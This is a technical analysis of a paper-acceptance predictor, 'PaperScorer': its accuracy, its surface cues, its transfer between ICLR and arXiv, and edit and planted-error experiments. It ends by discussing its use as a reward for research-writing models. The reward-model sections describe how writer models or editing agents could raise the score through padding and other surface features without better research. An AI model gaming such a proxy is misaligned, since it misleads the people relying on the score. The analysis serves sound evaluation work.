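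PaperScorer's score has a correlation of +0.48 with reviewers' average ratings, even though the model wasn't trained on ratings. Some correlation is expected because conferences mostly accept highly rated papers, so anything that predicts decisions will also track ratings. The correlation could not reach 1 because ratings are noisy. With the variances that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS 2014, a model that exactly predicted what all reviewers would agree on would have a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.88 with the average of three or four ratings. PaperScorer's correlation is a little over half of that.

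The score also correlates with later citations (about 0.25) for 678 papers from ICLR 2025, nearly as strongly as the reviewers' own ratings do (0.26). This is some evidence that the score tracks more than reviewers' habits. But acceptance may itself increase citations. Papers on popular topics also get cited more, and a model can easily detect a popular topic from the text.

### How much counted features could explain

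The feature probe is 11.1 points better than guessing on ICLR and 12.5 points better on arXiv, about 60% and 45% of the vision model's lead over guessing. These shares are rough because PaperScorer's main results cover only recent years, while the probe's results may cover more.

This does not matter on ICLR. In a separate experiment on about 2,500 ICLR test papers, the size of the full test set, the vision model scored 68.4% and the text model 67.0%, close to their results on recent papers. The text model is the better comparison because the probe also receives only text. It beats guessing by 16 or 17 points, depending on the years, and the probe achieves about two thirds of that gain. The probe's share is less certain on arXiv, because Konan and colleagues report 73.4% for an arXiv vision model in another table and don't explain why it differs from 77.5%. Using the lower figure would raise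 the probe's share from 45% to 53%.

The probe and the vision model could depend on different cues even if their accuracies were equal. Out of 1,000 ICLR papers, the probe would classify 611 correctly and the vision model 683. The number they both classify correctly could be anywhere from 294 to 611. A large overlap would suggest that the vision model mostly relies on features that correlate with the counts, while a small one would mean that it has learned something else. Konan and colleagues don't report the overlap, although they could calculate it from predictions they already have.

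They did append statistics such as page count, number of references and amount of mathematics to each paper and train the models again.

| Input | Change on ICLR 2025 (points) | Change on ICLR 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Images plus statistics | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Text plus statistics | +0.6 | +0.7 |

These changes are small enough to be chance. Konan and colleagues suggest that the models already get the same information from the paper, which is plausible because a vision model receives more page images for a longer paper. But the result would look the same if the models were using better evidence of quality that made the counts redundant, or if they had failed to use a list of numbers at the end of a long input. It would be more informative to measure how well the counts predict the models' acceptance scores. If length and a few other counts accounted for most of the variation in a model's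 scores, the model would probably be relying heavily on surface cues.

### What page images add

The vision model's lead over the text model is statistically significant on both ICLR and arXiv. Images contain the figures, which the text lacks, so the vision model may have benefited from their results, and also from layout and polish. A model given both the images and the full text did no better than a model given only the better of the two.

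The vision model's lead is less stable than the significance tests suggest. When Konan and colleagues trained on the smaller arXiv set, the text model with 7 billion parameters scored 71.7% on arXiv papers and the vision model 71.5%. With 3 billion parameters, the vision model led by about 3.6 points. The arXiv files have no coloured revisions, but the lead there varies so much that it is hard to use as a baseline for judging how much colour helps on ICLR.

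Konan and colleagues tested how much legible text the vision model needs by shrinking ten pages into a single image of 2380 by 1512 pixels and training a new model on these images. This reduced each page from about a million pixels to about 360,000. They then asked the original Qwen2.5 vision model to transcribe both versions.

| | One image per page | Ten pages in one image |
|---|---|---|
| Text transcribed word for word | about 80% | about 30% |
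| Accuracy on ICLR | 68.3% | 66.1% |
| AUC on ICLR | 0.736 | 0.704 |

Losing more than half of the legible text lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.2 points, to 66.1%, which matches the model that receives the full text. Konan and colleagues say this supports Huang's idea that a paper's overall look predicts acceptance, though they call the idea a conjecture.

If 30% of a 9,000-word paper is legible, the model can read 2,700 words. It could identify the topic and the main results if those words include the title, headings and captions. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* predicted review scores fairly well from only a title and abstract, so losing most of the text may not matter much. The transcription test also used a model without the fine-tuning, and a model that can't copy a sentence exactly may still recognise parts of it. Huang's images had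 about 6,000 pixels per page, far too few for a model to recognise any of the text, but his labels came from workshop papers.

A cleaner experiment would replace every word with random letters of the same length, keep the layout and figures, and retrain the model. Any remaining accuracy could not come from the prose. Blanking out the figures as well would leave only the layout to learn from.

### Reversed pages and smaller models

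Konan and colleagues also reversed the order of the pages, or of the sections for the text model, to test whether the models depended on a cue in a fixed position.

| Training order | Test order | Images (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 68.4 | 67.0 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Normal | Reversed | 66.1 | 64.9 |

The middle row is weak evidence about fixed positions, because a model trained on reversed papers can learn that the title page comes last. The bottom row is the better test. However, it uses a separate set of about 1,250 papers, and Konan and colleagues don't give the accuracy on those papers in normal order. The loss of about two points makes it unlikely that the models depend mainly on a cue such as the height of the introduction on the first image.

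But reversing the order leaves many surface cues intact, including the paper's length, figures, topic words and colours. The small loss also suggests that the models hardly use the order of the argument. This doesn't prove that they ignore the content, because a person could still judge a paper fairly well from shuffled pages. It fits best with a model that adds up evidence from all over the paper, and that evidence could be a strong result in a table or just the number of tables.

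Model size has little effect on accuracy. On ICLR, the 3-billion-parameter vision model is 1.2 points less accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one, while the smaller text model is 1.1 points more accurate. A 14-billion-parameter text model is one point more accurate. Most of these differences could be due to chance. By contrast, DeepReview's 14-billion-parameter model is about five points more accurate on ICLR than its 7-billion-parameter model.

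Larger versions of PaperScorer do no better than smaller ones, which is consistent with the models using cues simple enough for a small model to learn. If the task required following difficult arguments, the larger models should do better. This is weak evidence, though, because a shortage of training data may be limiting all three sizes. About 21,000 noisy decisions may not be enough to teach even a large model to recognise good research. The noise itself would limit every model to roughly 80%, but all three are well below that.

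### Failures on middle-rated papers

PaperScorer is most accurate on papers that reviewers rated very high or very low, and close to chance on those in between. It does worst on papers between the 40th and 50th percentiles of their year's ratings. The prompted models are also near chance in that range.

This pattern isn't evidence for or against shortcuts, because another committee might well have decided differently on papers with borderline ratings. Even a model that judged research perfectly would often be wrong about those decisions. PaperScorer's confidence reflects some of this uncertainty. After calibration on separate papers, it is at least 70% confident about roughly a third of ICLR papers, and nearly 80% of those predictions are right. This implies an accuracy of a little over 60% on the other two thirds. At ICLR's real acceptance rate of about 31%, only 47% of the papers it predicts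 will be accepted actually are.

Konan and colleagues also report that the prompted models fail on the highest-rated papers, where PaperScorer stays accurate. PaperScorer may have learned to recognise excellent work, but the cut-off could also explain the difference. Most highly rated papers are accepted, so a model that rejects too often will be wrong about them however well it ranks papers. GPT-5.5 rejects most papers under its default cut-off. With a tuned cut-off and images as input, it identifies 87% of accepted ICLR papers and only 40% of rejected ones, which is hard to reconcile with failing on the best papers. The ratings analysis may therefore have used decisions made with the default cut-off.

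### Moving between ICLR and arXiv

A model that judges research should keep most of its accuracy on papers from another collection. Konan and colleagues tested each model on both collections. The models in this table all have 7 billion parameters.

| Training papers | Images, ICLR test (%) | Images, arXiv test (%) | Text, ICLR test (%) | Text, arXiv test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (21,141) | 68.3 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
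| arXiv, small set (20,962) | 59.8 | 71.5 | 62.6 | 71.7 |
| arXiv, full set (71,124) | 60.7 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 74.2 |

The vision model trained on the full arXiv set scores 60.7% on ICLR. This is no better than the feature probe, which counts words and figures and scores 61.1%, although the probe was fitted to ICLR decisions. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models in the table above were not trained on decisions from either source, yet all score above 60.7%, though Claude does so only slightly. The vision model trained on ICLR scores 64.2% on arXiv and misclassifies half of the accepted papers there.

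Moving the cut-off doesn't fix this for the vision models. When Konan and colleagues chose a new cut-off using a small labelled sample from the target source, the models correctly identified more than 88% of accepted papers but less than 40% of rejected ones, and accuracy stayed the same. Even the best possible cut-off, chosen with the test labels, hardly helped, because the models rank unfamiliar papers less well and changing the cut-off doesn't change the ranking. A new cut-off may help the ICLR text model, which has an AUC of 0.723 on arXiv but predicts acceptance for only 18.5% of papers. If its scores have roughly bell-shaped distributions, that AUC would allow an accuracy of about 66% instead of 59.5%.

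Training on the full arXiv set instead of the small one added about 50,000 papers and raised the vision model's accuracy on arXiv by 6 points. On ICLR, its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points and its AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.653. The text model gained 2.5 points on arXiv and lost 0.6 on ICLR. If the additional papers had taught the models to recognise better research in general, ICLR accuracy should have risen as well, but nearly all of the improvement was limited to the arXiv collection.

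Some of that could be knowledge about research. The arXiv set includes many papers from computer vision and language conferences, and learning what makes an image segmentation experiment convincing may not help with ICLR submissions. It could also be venue style: the topics, formats and habits that a particular conference rewards. Or the models may have learned to recognise the implied rejects, which differ from papers that ICLR turned down. All three explanations predict better results on arXiv and little change on ICLR, so the transfer results can't distinguish between them.

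Konan and colleagues ran the ICLR vision model on the ICLR papers in the arXiv test set, which have the same venue but different files and inferred rejections. The model scored 73.9%, so the new file format doesn't seem to cause the failure on arXiv as a whole. But with only 105 papers, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 82%.

Another problem with that figure is that many accepted ICLR papers in the arXiv test set may have been among the model's training papers. The ICLR dataset was balanced by dropping rejected papers, so it keeps most of the accepted ones, and 85% of it is used for training. Konan and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates. The model found 78% of the accepted ICLR papers in the arXiv test set, compared with 69% in the ordinary ICLR test, as one would expect if it had been trained on some of them.

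Changes from year to year seem to matter less than the change of source. Leaving 2026 papers out of training lowered the vision model's accuracy on ICLR 2026 from 66.5% to 62.6%, and the text model's from 63.7% to 63.5%. Most of the vision model's loss may come from having less data, because leaving out 2026 removes 40% of the training papers and also lowered its accuracy on 2025 papers by 2.8 points. The results are therefore only weak evidence that visual cues go out of date faster than textual ones.

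### The AAAI gap

Accuracy also varies between conferences within the arXiv set. On papers from the two large computer vision conferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro ties with PaperScorer for CVPR and beats it for ICCV. On AAAI papers, PaperScorer's accuracy is suspiciously high at nearly 90%, about 40 points above the prompted models.

Better judgment of content probably doesn't explain a gap that large. The best prompted models are right about 68% of the time across the arXiv set, so they detect some of what separates accepted papers from the rest. If AAAI's accepted papers were clearly better than its implied rejects, these models should detect some of that difference too. Venue style is also a poor explanation, because AAAI's reviewers would need preferences so consistent that a model could predict their decisions more accurately than the estimated noise in peer review allows.

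The remaining explanation is some peculiarity of the collection, such as a leftover trace of the decision or an unusual pool of implied rejects. Running the ICLR-trained model on the AAAI papers would help test this. That model never saw AAAI labels in training, so if it also performed at chance, the 90% would have to come from something learned within the AAAI collection.

If 15% of the arXiv test papers came from AAAI, PaperScorer's accuracy on the rest would be about 75%, compared with the headline figure of 77.5%.

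## Editing papers to see what moves the predicted score

The most direct way to find out whether a model relies on a cue is to change the cue in a paper and score the paper again. Topic, year and authors are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference in score, though they could explain a correlation between the cue and the model's scores across different papers.

### PaperScorer's attention map

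An attention map shows how much weight a language model gives to each token of its input when it produces an answer. Konan and colleagues took the weights from PaperScorer's last layer at the point where it outputs "Accept" or "Reject". If $\alpha_i$ is the average weight on token $i$ of the paper, that token's share is

$$a_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

They then added up the shares by section. In the median paper, the discussion received 37% of the attention, the experiments 28%, the methodology 15%, the introduction 9% and the background 7%.

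These figures don't show that the discussion matters most to the decision. The model processes a paper from start to finish, so by the last layer its internal representation of a word in the discussion can contain information from the introduction. The discussion is also closest to the answer, and the model may give more weight to nearby text. Konan and colleagues trained other models on papers in reversed order, so they could check whether the discussion still gets as much attention when it is near the front, but they don't report this. Attention also doesn't show whether a heavily weighted section raised or lowered the acceptance score.

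### Invariance and sensitivity tests

Invariance tests and sensitivity tests are most informative when used together. An invariance test changes a cue without changing the research, for example by padding the text or replacing old references with newer ones that support the same point. A sensitivity test changes the research itself, for example by planting an error or reversing a result, while keeping cues such as length and layout the same.

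| Score after changing the cue | Score after damaging the research | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Falls | The model responds to the research and ignores this cue |
| Changes | Stays the same | The model relies on the cue and misses the damage |
| Changes | Falls | The model uses both, and the sizes show which matters more |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The score depends on something else, such as topic, or the edits were too small |

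Any edit can have side effects. If a language model rewrites a paragraph to plant an error, it may also change the style. Researchers therefore need control edits, which alter about as much text without touching the property under test. Writing $s(x)$ for the acceptance score of paper $x$, the effect of an edit is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[s(x_{\text{edit}}) - s(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[s(x_{\text{control}}) - s(x)\right].$$

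A score that forecasts the decision can reasonably rise with padding if reviewers reward it, and a planted error should lower the score only if reviewers would probably notice the error. If the score is meant to measure research quality, any serious error should lower it, even one that reviewers would miss.

### The PaperScorer edit experiment

Konan and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, to edit 30 papers accepted at ICLR 2026 with low presentation scores from reviewers. PaperScorer's text model had given each paper an acceptance score between 0.45 and 0.50, narrowly predicting rejection. Separate agents worked on each of five sections, with up to four rounds of edits per section. The agents could improve the framing, order, explanation and technical detail, but could not change any numerical result. The text model scored about 600 versions.

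The researchers sorted the edits into five types using the agents' own summaries of what they had changed:

- Substantiation brings evidence from tables and figures into the text.
- Formalisation adds notation, definitions or proof structure.
- Narrative edits reorganise a section or reframe its motivation.
- Calibration tones down claims that go beyond the results.
- Nuance clarifies ambiguous phrases and defines terms.

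| Section | Largest change in acceptance score (points) | Edit types that helped (%) | Edit types that hurt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 5.4 to 6.1 | Narrative +24 | Substantiation −29 |
| Experiments | 5.4 to 6.1 | Narrative +12 | None reported |
| Methodology | 4.7 | Formalisation +14 | All other types |
| Introduction | 3.9 to 4.2 | Nuance +11, calibration +5 | Narrative −13 |
| Background | 3.9 to 4.2 | Substantiation +8, narrative +8 | Nuance −12 |

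The percentages for edit types are hard to interpret because Konan and colleagues call them success rates without giving the baseline. They are probably not average changes in the acceptance score, because an average rise of 24 points would take a typical paper in this sample past 0.7, and the researchers report that style edits stayed below that level. The agents also chose which type of edit to make, so narrative edits may have done well in discussions because the agents made them where a discussion was badly organised.

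The changes by section are small, though a five-point rise is enough to turn a predicted rejection into a predicted acceptance for these papers. Konan and colleagues note that the order of the sections by score change matches the attention map. But the sections differ by only about two points, and the researchers say this could also be because authors polish their introductions more carefully and leave less to improve.

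### How much of the rise is real

The reported figure for each section is the largest change across four rounds, which is biased upward. Suppose the edits did nothing except move the score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of five points. The largest of four independent changes would still average

$$1.03 \times 5 \approx 5.1 \text{ points},$$

about as much as the experiment found. The bias would be less than a fifth of that if the researchers averaged the 30 papers in each round before taking the largest value, and they don't specify which they did. They do report that most of the improvement came in the first round, which random changes alone would be unlikely to produce. The average change after the first round would be free of this bias, but they don't give it.

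The scores could also have risen because of how the papers were chosen. PaperScorer gives most accepted papers a score above 0.5, so these 30 had unusually low scores. If accidents of wording were partly responsible, almost any rewording would tend to raise the scores. Applying the same edits to rejected papers with scores just above 0.5 would test this, because there the same effect would tend to lower scores.

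A score near 0.5 is also the easiest to move. A rise from 0.475 to 0.535 is a change of about 0.24 in log-odds. The same change in log-odds would raise a score of 0.90 only to 0.92.

The appendix describes no control edits, such as neutral rewording or deliberately worse writing. Konan and colleagues also don't report whether the agents' edits made the papers longer. Length is the strongest surface cue in their feature probe, so a longer explanation might have raised the score whether or not it was clearer. They write in one passage that the agents received PaperScorer's score after each round, but in another that the agents worked without it. If the agents saw the scores, they could have been searching for whatever raised them.

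Even a real rise in the predicted score wouldn't show that the model relies on a shortcut. The reviewers had marked these papers down for presentation, so clearer versions may deserve higher scores. In the experiment by Feld and colleagues, professional editing raised the ratings that economists gave papers. Some edits also changed a paper's content, because they involved a missing definition or an admitted weakness.

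Konan and colleagues suggest that style edits can raise a score only up to some point below 0.7, their threshold for a confident prediction. The experiment can't establish such a limit, because the agents edited only one section at a time. If the gains from all five sections were real and added up in log-odds, a paper's score would rise from 0.475 to about 0.71.

The experiment included no sensitivity test. Nobody appears to have planted an error in a paper and checked whether PaperScorer's acceptance score falls.

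### Breaking a paper's logic

The best-controlled experiment of this kind tests models that write reviews. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) edited 133 accepted papers from machine learning and language conferences. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify which results support each conclusion and which conclusions support the main finding, then to break one of these links and change the paper's text to match.

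It broke the links in three ways:

- It turned a correlation into a causal claim, reversed the direction of a causal claim, or removed a condition from a finding.
- It added an unsupported result to a conclusion. For example, a paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy now also claimed an "even greater improvement of 7%".
- It weakened or reversed a result, such as by lowering a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, and left the conclusion drawn from it in place.

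Dycke and Gurevych made 391 damaged versions of papers, with edits meant to make them less sound, and 540 neutral versions. For the neutral versions, they switched between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language errors, or moved captions and added spaces. The neutral edits changed slightly more text on average than the damaging ones, which makes them a good control. Three researchers checked a sample of the damaged versions and judged that 90% of the edits did make the paper less sound.

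Twelve automatic reviewers then assessed the papers. Most were general models given a prompt, but two, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, had been trained on peer review data. If a reviewer detected the damage, its overall score should fall, its comments should become less positive, and more of them should concern soundness. None of the twelve showed a significant difference between damaged and neutral versions on any of these measures.

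The effects were also very small, which matters because a non-significant result can hide a real effect. Dycke and Gurevych divided the difference between damaged and neutral versions by the standard deviation for neutral ones, then averaged the absolute values over the three measures. Reviewer2 had the highest value, 0.126, and DeepReviewer had 0.042. The twelve values averaged 0.057, close to the roughly 0.053 that chance alone would produce with samples of this size if the edits were independent and equally variable. An artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted problem and lowered its score reached 1.70, so the measures can detect a reviewer that responds to the damage.

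DeepReviewer's result matters most for acceptance prediction because the model belongs to the DeepReview family. The DeepReview models that Konan and colleagues tested predicted 60% to 65% of ICLR decisions correctly. So a model can predict decisions better than chance and still hardly respond when a paper's conclusions no longer follow from its results.

DeepReviewer may still be a good forecaster. Dycke and Gurevych didn't give the damaged papers to human reviewers, who might also have missed a single altered sentence. The general models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind those of 2026, so the result may not hold for current models.

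*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found similarly small changes in scores. Edits aimed at a paper's soundness lowered the overall rating by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 10, and edits aimed at its contribution or presentation lowered it by 0.04. The soundness edits changed the soundness rating by less than 0.01 on a four-point scale. The study also used equivalence tests, which can support a claim of no effect because they check whether an effect is small enough to ignore.

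By contrast, *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, reports an earlier experiment in which Tyser and colleagues (2024) added flaws to manuscripts and found that language models' scores responded to overclaiming, citation problems and theoretical errors. The results may differ because the types of flaw did. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a model can spot some errors from memory, such as a wrong version of a standard formula, but can detect their edits only by comparing one part of the paper with another.

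### Rewriting the text

Rewriting a whole paper seems to move scores more. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers and compared scores from prompted AI reviewers before and after. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a 1-to-10 scale. The rewriting added no experiments, so new evidence can't explain the rise.

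Baumann and colleagues attribute the rise to style, and they found more hedging and emphatic words in the rewritten papers. But the test didn't isolate the effect of style, because the rewriting model had the original review and could answer its criticisms, add citations and explain the existing results at greater length. Some of the additions were interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The higher scores could have come from the style, useful clarifications or false claims.

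The rise after a complete rewrite is about six times as large as the 0.07-point fall after the soundness edits. But the two figures come from different papers and reviewers, and a rewrite changes far more text, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much style matters relative to soundness. A fair comparison would use the same papers for both, with rewrites and soundness edits of similar size.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a similar rise. After a first revision, the average score given by language models rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers written by humans and from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers written by language models. These figures don't separate the effect of better wording from the effect of changes in content either.

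The bachelor's thesis *Surface or Substance?* (Al-Amodi, 2026) tests a narrower edit on ICLR 2024 abstracts, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 100. Removing numerical results and statements of scale lowered the score by 1.97 points, and adding plausible ones to abstracts without them raised it by 1.64. Al-Amodi treats the numbers as framing, but the model may have been responding to content. An abstract that reports a 23% improvement gives more information than one that only reports an improvement, and adding numbers adds claims that weren't in the original. Scores based on abstracts alone also may not carry over to whole papers.

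### Planted errors as material for a score test

Several other studies plant errors in papers but measure whether a reviewer finds them, not whether its score changes. A reviewer could mention an error and still give the same score. PaperScorer writes no review, so only its score can show whether it detected an error. The papers and methods from these studies could still be used to test whether planted errors change a score.

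The main lesson from studies that plant errors in papers is that the difficulty of the errors matters. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. General models caught the first, basic set too easily for the benchmark to be useful, and making harder errors required deleting text as well as altering it. *FLAWS* (2025) used two language models to propose errors and then filtered out invalid and easy ones. The filters kept 39% of the errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 7% of those from GPT-5. A test of how errors change a predicted score would overestimate the model's sensitivity if it used only obvious errors, and might miss a response to serious errors if it used only subtle ones.

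*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades the errors it adds to papers as subtle, clear or blatant. It uses 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, each with one clean copy and three damaged ones. The astrophysics papers contain 177 errors and the machine learning papers 180, involving mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters. An acceptance score that fell further as the errors became more severe would be much better evidence of sensitivity than a single average difference. However, each damaged copy contains four errors of different types, so its score wouldn't show which error mattered.

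*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses papers whose text contradicts their figures, and some of these contradictions can be detected only from the figure itself. Scoring those papers with PaperScorer's vision model would help show whether its advantage over the text model comes from the results in the figures or just from how the figures look.

### Cues nobody has changed on their own

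The main cues in the feature classifiers include length, appendices, theorems, equations, the age of references, sentence length and the word "ablation". No published study appears to have changed any one of these cues by itself and rescored the papers with a trained acceptance predictor. Dycke and Gurevych's neutral edits changed spelling, grammar, voice and layout, which these classifiers do not count directly.

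Most of these cues would be easy to edit, but an edit can affect the score only if it changes text the model receives. PaperScorer's input stops at the reference list, so changing that list or cutting an appendix after it would not change the score. The appendix and references can affect the score only through mentions and citations in the main text.

| Cue | Possible edit | What could go wrong |
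|---|---|---|
| Length | Restate existing points in more words | Padding makes the paper harder to read |
| Appendix | Add or remove pointers to it in the main text | Readers lose useful directions |
| Theorems | Rename lemmas and propositions as "claims" | The new names may look unusual |
| Equations | Write short formulas out in words | The text becomes longer and less precise |
| Recent references | Replace an older citation with a newer one for the same point | The newer paper may not support the point equally well |
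| Sentence length | Split long sentences in two | The writing may become clearer |
| "Ablation" | Use another name for the same experiment | Few side effects |

In the feature probe, an ICLR paper's predicted chance of acceptance rises from 50% to 61.5% if it is one standard deviation longer. If padding a paper raised PaperScorer's score by about as much, PaperScorer would be relying on length itself. If padding had no effect, it would probably be responding to something longer papers usually contain, such as additional experiments.

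## Using an acceptance predictor as a reward for research

An acceptance score that rises with padding does little harm until people or programs choose, edit or write papers to get a high score. A reward model is a learned scoring function used to select another model's outputs or to train that model. Over-optimisation means raising the score so far that it no longer tracks what it is meant to measure.

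An acceptance score has three main uses, listed here from the least pressure on the score to the most:

- Ranking: a program orders papers that already exist, for example in search results.
- Selection: a model generates several ideas or papers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score.
- Training: a program adjusts a writer model so that it produces high-scoring papers more often.

Ranking papers by predicted acceptance is safest while authors don't know about the score. Once they know, they can edit a paper, score it again and keep the edits that raised the score, which is closer to training than to ranking.

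### A worked example

Suppose a predictor gives each paper the reward

$$R = 0.6\,Q + 0.8\,S,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the research and $S$ is any surface property that raises the score without improving the research. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are unrelated. The reward then also has a standard deviation of 1, because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$.

A program that picks the highest-scoring of 16 random papers gets a reward that is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Quality rises by $0.6 \times 1.77 = 1.06$ and surface by $0.8 \times 1.77 = 1.41$. Picking with a perfect judge of quality would raise quality by 1.77, so this selection is useful but far from ideal. An author can gain almost as much reward, 1.6, by adding two standard deviations of surface to a paper without changing the research.

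| Action | Reward | Quality | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 16 papers | +1.77 | +1.06 | +1.41 |
| Pick the best of 16 drafts that differ little in quality | +1.45 | +0.13 | +1.72 |
| Add two standard deviations of surface | +1.60 | 0 | +2.00 |
| Add the same surface at the expense of the research | +1.24 | −0.60 | +2.00 |

The second row is closer to the case where one model writes all the candidates. Its drafts on a topic may vary a lot in length and wording but share much the same idea. The assumed variance in quality among them is a tenth of that across the field, so selection mostly picks for surface features. In the last row, padding takes space from an experiment, and each standard deviation of surface features lowers quality by 0.3. Selection still raises the reward but makes the research worse.

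In real papers, surface features and quality are probably correlated, which is why surface cues help prediction. If that correlation is 0.3, perhaps because more experiments fill more pages, the reward's correlation with quality rises from 0.60 to 0.74. If half of all authors, good and bad alike, then pad their papers by two standard deviations, it drops back to about 0.60. If every author padded equally, papers would get longer but their ranking wouldn't change.

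Training can raise the reward much further than selection can. Raising it by five standard deviations through selection would require choosing from about two million papers. Training has no such limit, because each round starts from a writing model that already scores higher than the previous one. Training can also produce papers unlike any the predictor has learned from, and the predictor's accuracy on such papers is unknown.

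### Ranking papers and advising a reviewer

Konan and colleagues tried out PaperScorer's score in literature search. They used LitSearch, a benchmark that pairs plain-language questions with the papers a good search should find. They kept 148 hard questions for which BM25, a standard keyword method, found no target paper in its top five results. Each search method supplied 200 candidates per question, which they reordered by

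$$0.3\,z + 0.7\,p_{\text{accept}},$$

where $z$ is how many standard deviations a candidate's relevance is above the average for that question. A rise in acceptance score from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore counts as much as 1.9 standard deviations of relevance. With candidates from a search model that compares meanings rather than keywords, reordering raised the share of target papers in the top ten by 8.7%. If that means percentage points, it is about 13 of the 150 target papers.

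This is a real benefit, but not necessarily evidence of good judgment. The target papers are ones that other researchers cited, and accepted papers get cited more. A search for overlooked work could get worse results from the same formula. The questions are also linked to the arXiv collection that supplied PaperScorer's training papers, and Konan and colleagues don't mention leaving those papers out. The model may therefore have reproduced some decisions from its training data instead of predicting them.

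They also gave PaperScorer's score to a reviewing agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The agent reviewed 500 ICLR papers, of which ICLR had accepted 30%. It reviewed them once on its own and once with PaperScorer's prediction and confidence, with instructions to weigh these against its own view.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 63.0 | 315 |
| PaperScorer's vision model alone | 69.6 | 348 |
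| Rejecting every paper | 70.0 | 350 |
| Claude Code with PaperScorer | 70.6 | 353 |

Giving the agent the score raised its accuracy by 7.6 points, but it still got only three more papers right than a program that rejects everything. Most of the gain came from 68 papers that the agent switched from accept to reject, 78% of them correctly. The agent also switched 40 papers from reject to accept and was right on half of them. Accepting papers at random would be right 30% of the time, so the score does carry information. The gain was 13 points for 2025 papers and 4 for 2026 papers.

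The quality of the written reviews hardly changed. GPT-5.5 scored them against the human reviews on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 4.28 to 4.33. GPT-5.5 could see the conference's explanation of its decision, so it may have given higher scores to reviews that reached the same verdict.

### What an "accept" means at a real conference

PaperScorer learned from equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so its raw score overstates the chance of acceptance at a real conference. Konan and colleagues correct for this with

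$$p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\tau} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of the raw score, $\pi$ is the conference's acceptance rate, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The constant $\tau$, 1.25 for the ICLR vision model, reduces overconfidence. A raw score of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41. At an acceptance rate of 31%, the corrected log-odds are $0.32 - 0.80 = -0.48$, a probability of 38%.

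The model still predicts "accept" for this paper because 38% is above the conference's average of 31%. An accept prediction therefore means only that a paper has an above-average chance. On ICLR papers at their natural acceptance rate, 47% of accept predictions and 82% of reject predictions are correct. Overall accuracy on these papers is 65.6%, about three points lower than the accuracy from rejecting every paper. On arXiv papers, 56% of accept predictions and 91% of reject predictions are correct.

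PaperScorer is a reasonably good ranking signal. The papers it would accept were accepted at one and a half times the rate of papers overall. It would be a poor filter, though, because 18% of the papers it rejected would have been accepted.

The correction also assumes that new papers resemble the old ones. If a writer model learns what raises the score, papers with a corrected probability of 60% may no longer be accepted 60% of the time. The formula can't account for this, because its only input is the score.

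PaperScorer's correlation with later citations is about 0.25, with a margin of error of about 0.07. If this held for generated papers, choosing the best of 16 would raise citations by about $0.25 \times 1.77 = 0.44$ standard deviations. That estimate is probably optimistic, because some of the correlation likely comes from popular topics, and 16 drafts on the same question share a topic.

### Filtering ideas before running them

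Selection by a learned score is less risky when the final judgment rests on something else. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches for better algorithms for mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a fixed space. A language model proposes an idea, and a reward model predicts the rating that ICLR reviewers would give it. If the prediction is 5.5 or lower, the agent drops the idea. Otherwise, it writes a program, runs it and measures the result.

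The reward model is Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on 24,445 ICLR abstracts and their average ratings. On 100 abstracts from ICLR 2025, it correctly predicted 72% of the time whether the rating was above 5.5. Three researchers scored 65%, GPT-5 53%, and Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning 37%.

Yu and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random guessing, but always guessing the more common label would probably have scored higher. Konan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning accepts nearly every paper. If it did so here, its score implies that only about 37 of the 100 abstracts were above the threshold, and calling every idea bad would score 63%. The reward model's lead would then be nine points, roughly the margin of error for 100 abstracts.

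The filter blocked 151 ideas; 108 of them failed to run and 43 succeeded. It saves computing time only if the ideas it let through failed less often than the blocked ones did. Even so, a surface cue can do only limited damage in this system. It can make the agent discard a good idea or waste time on a bad one, but it can't make a poor circle packing measure as a good one. The agent beat the best human result on two of eight problems, both circle packings.

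For most research, running a program can't show whether the work is good. An acceptance predictor is most attractive as a reward in these cases, but nothing else would catch its mistakes there.

### CycleResearcher

The clearest test so far of a writer trained on review scores comes from Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*. They trained two models. CycleReviewer, the reward model, reads a paper and writes several simulated reviews, each with an overall score from 1 to 10. CycleResearcher, the writer, first learned from about 12,700 accepted papers and then from CycleReviewer's scores:

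1. The writer receives a list of references with their abstracts and writes three complete papers.
2. CycleReviewer scores each paper by averaging its simulated reviews.
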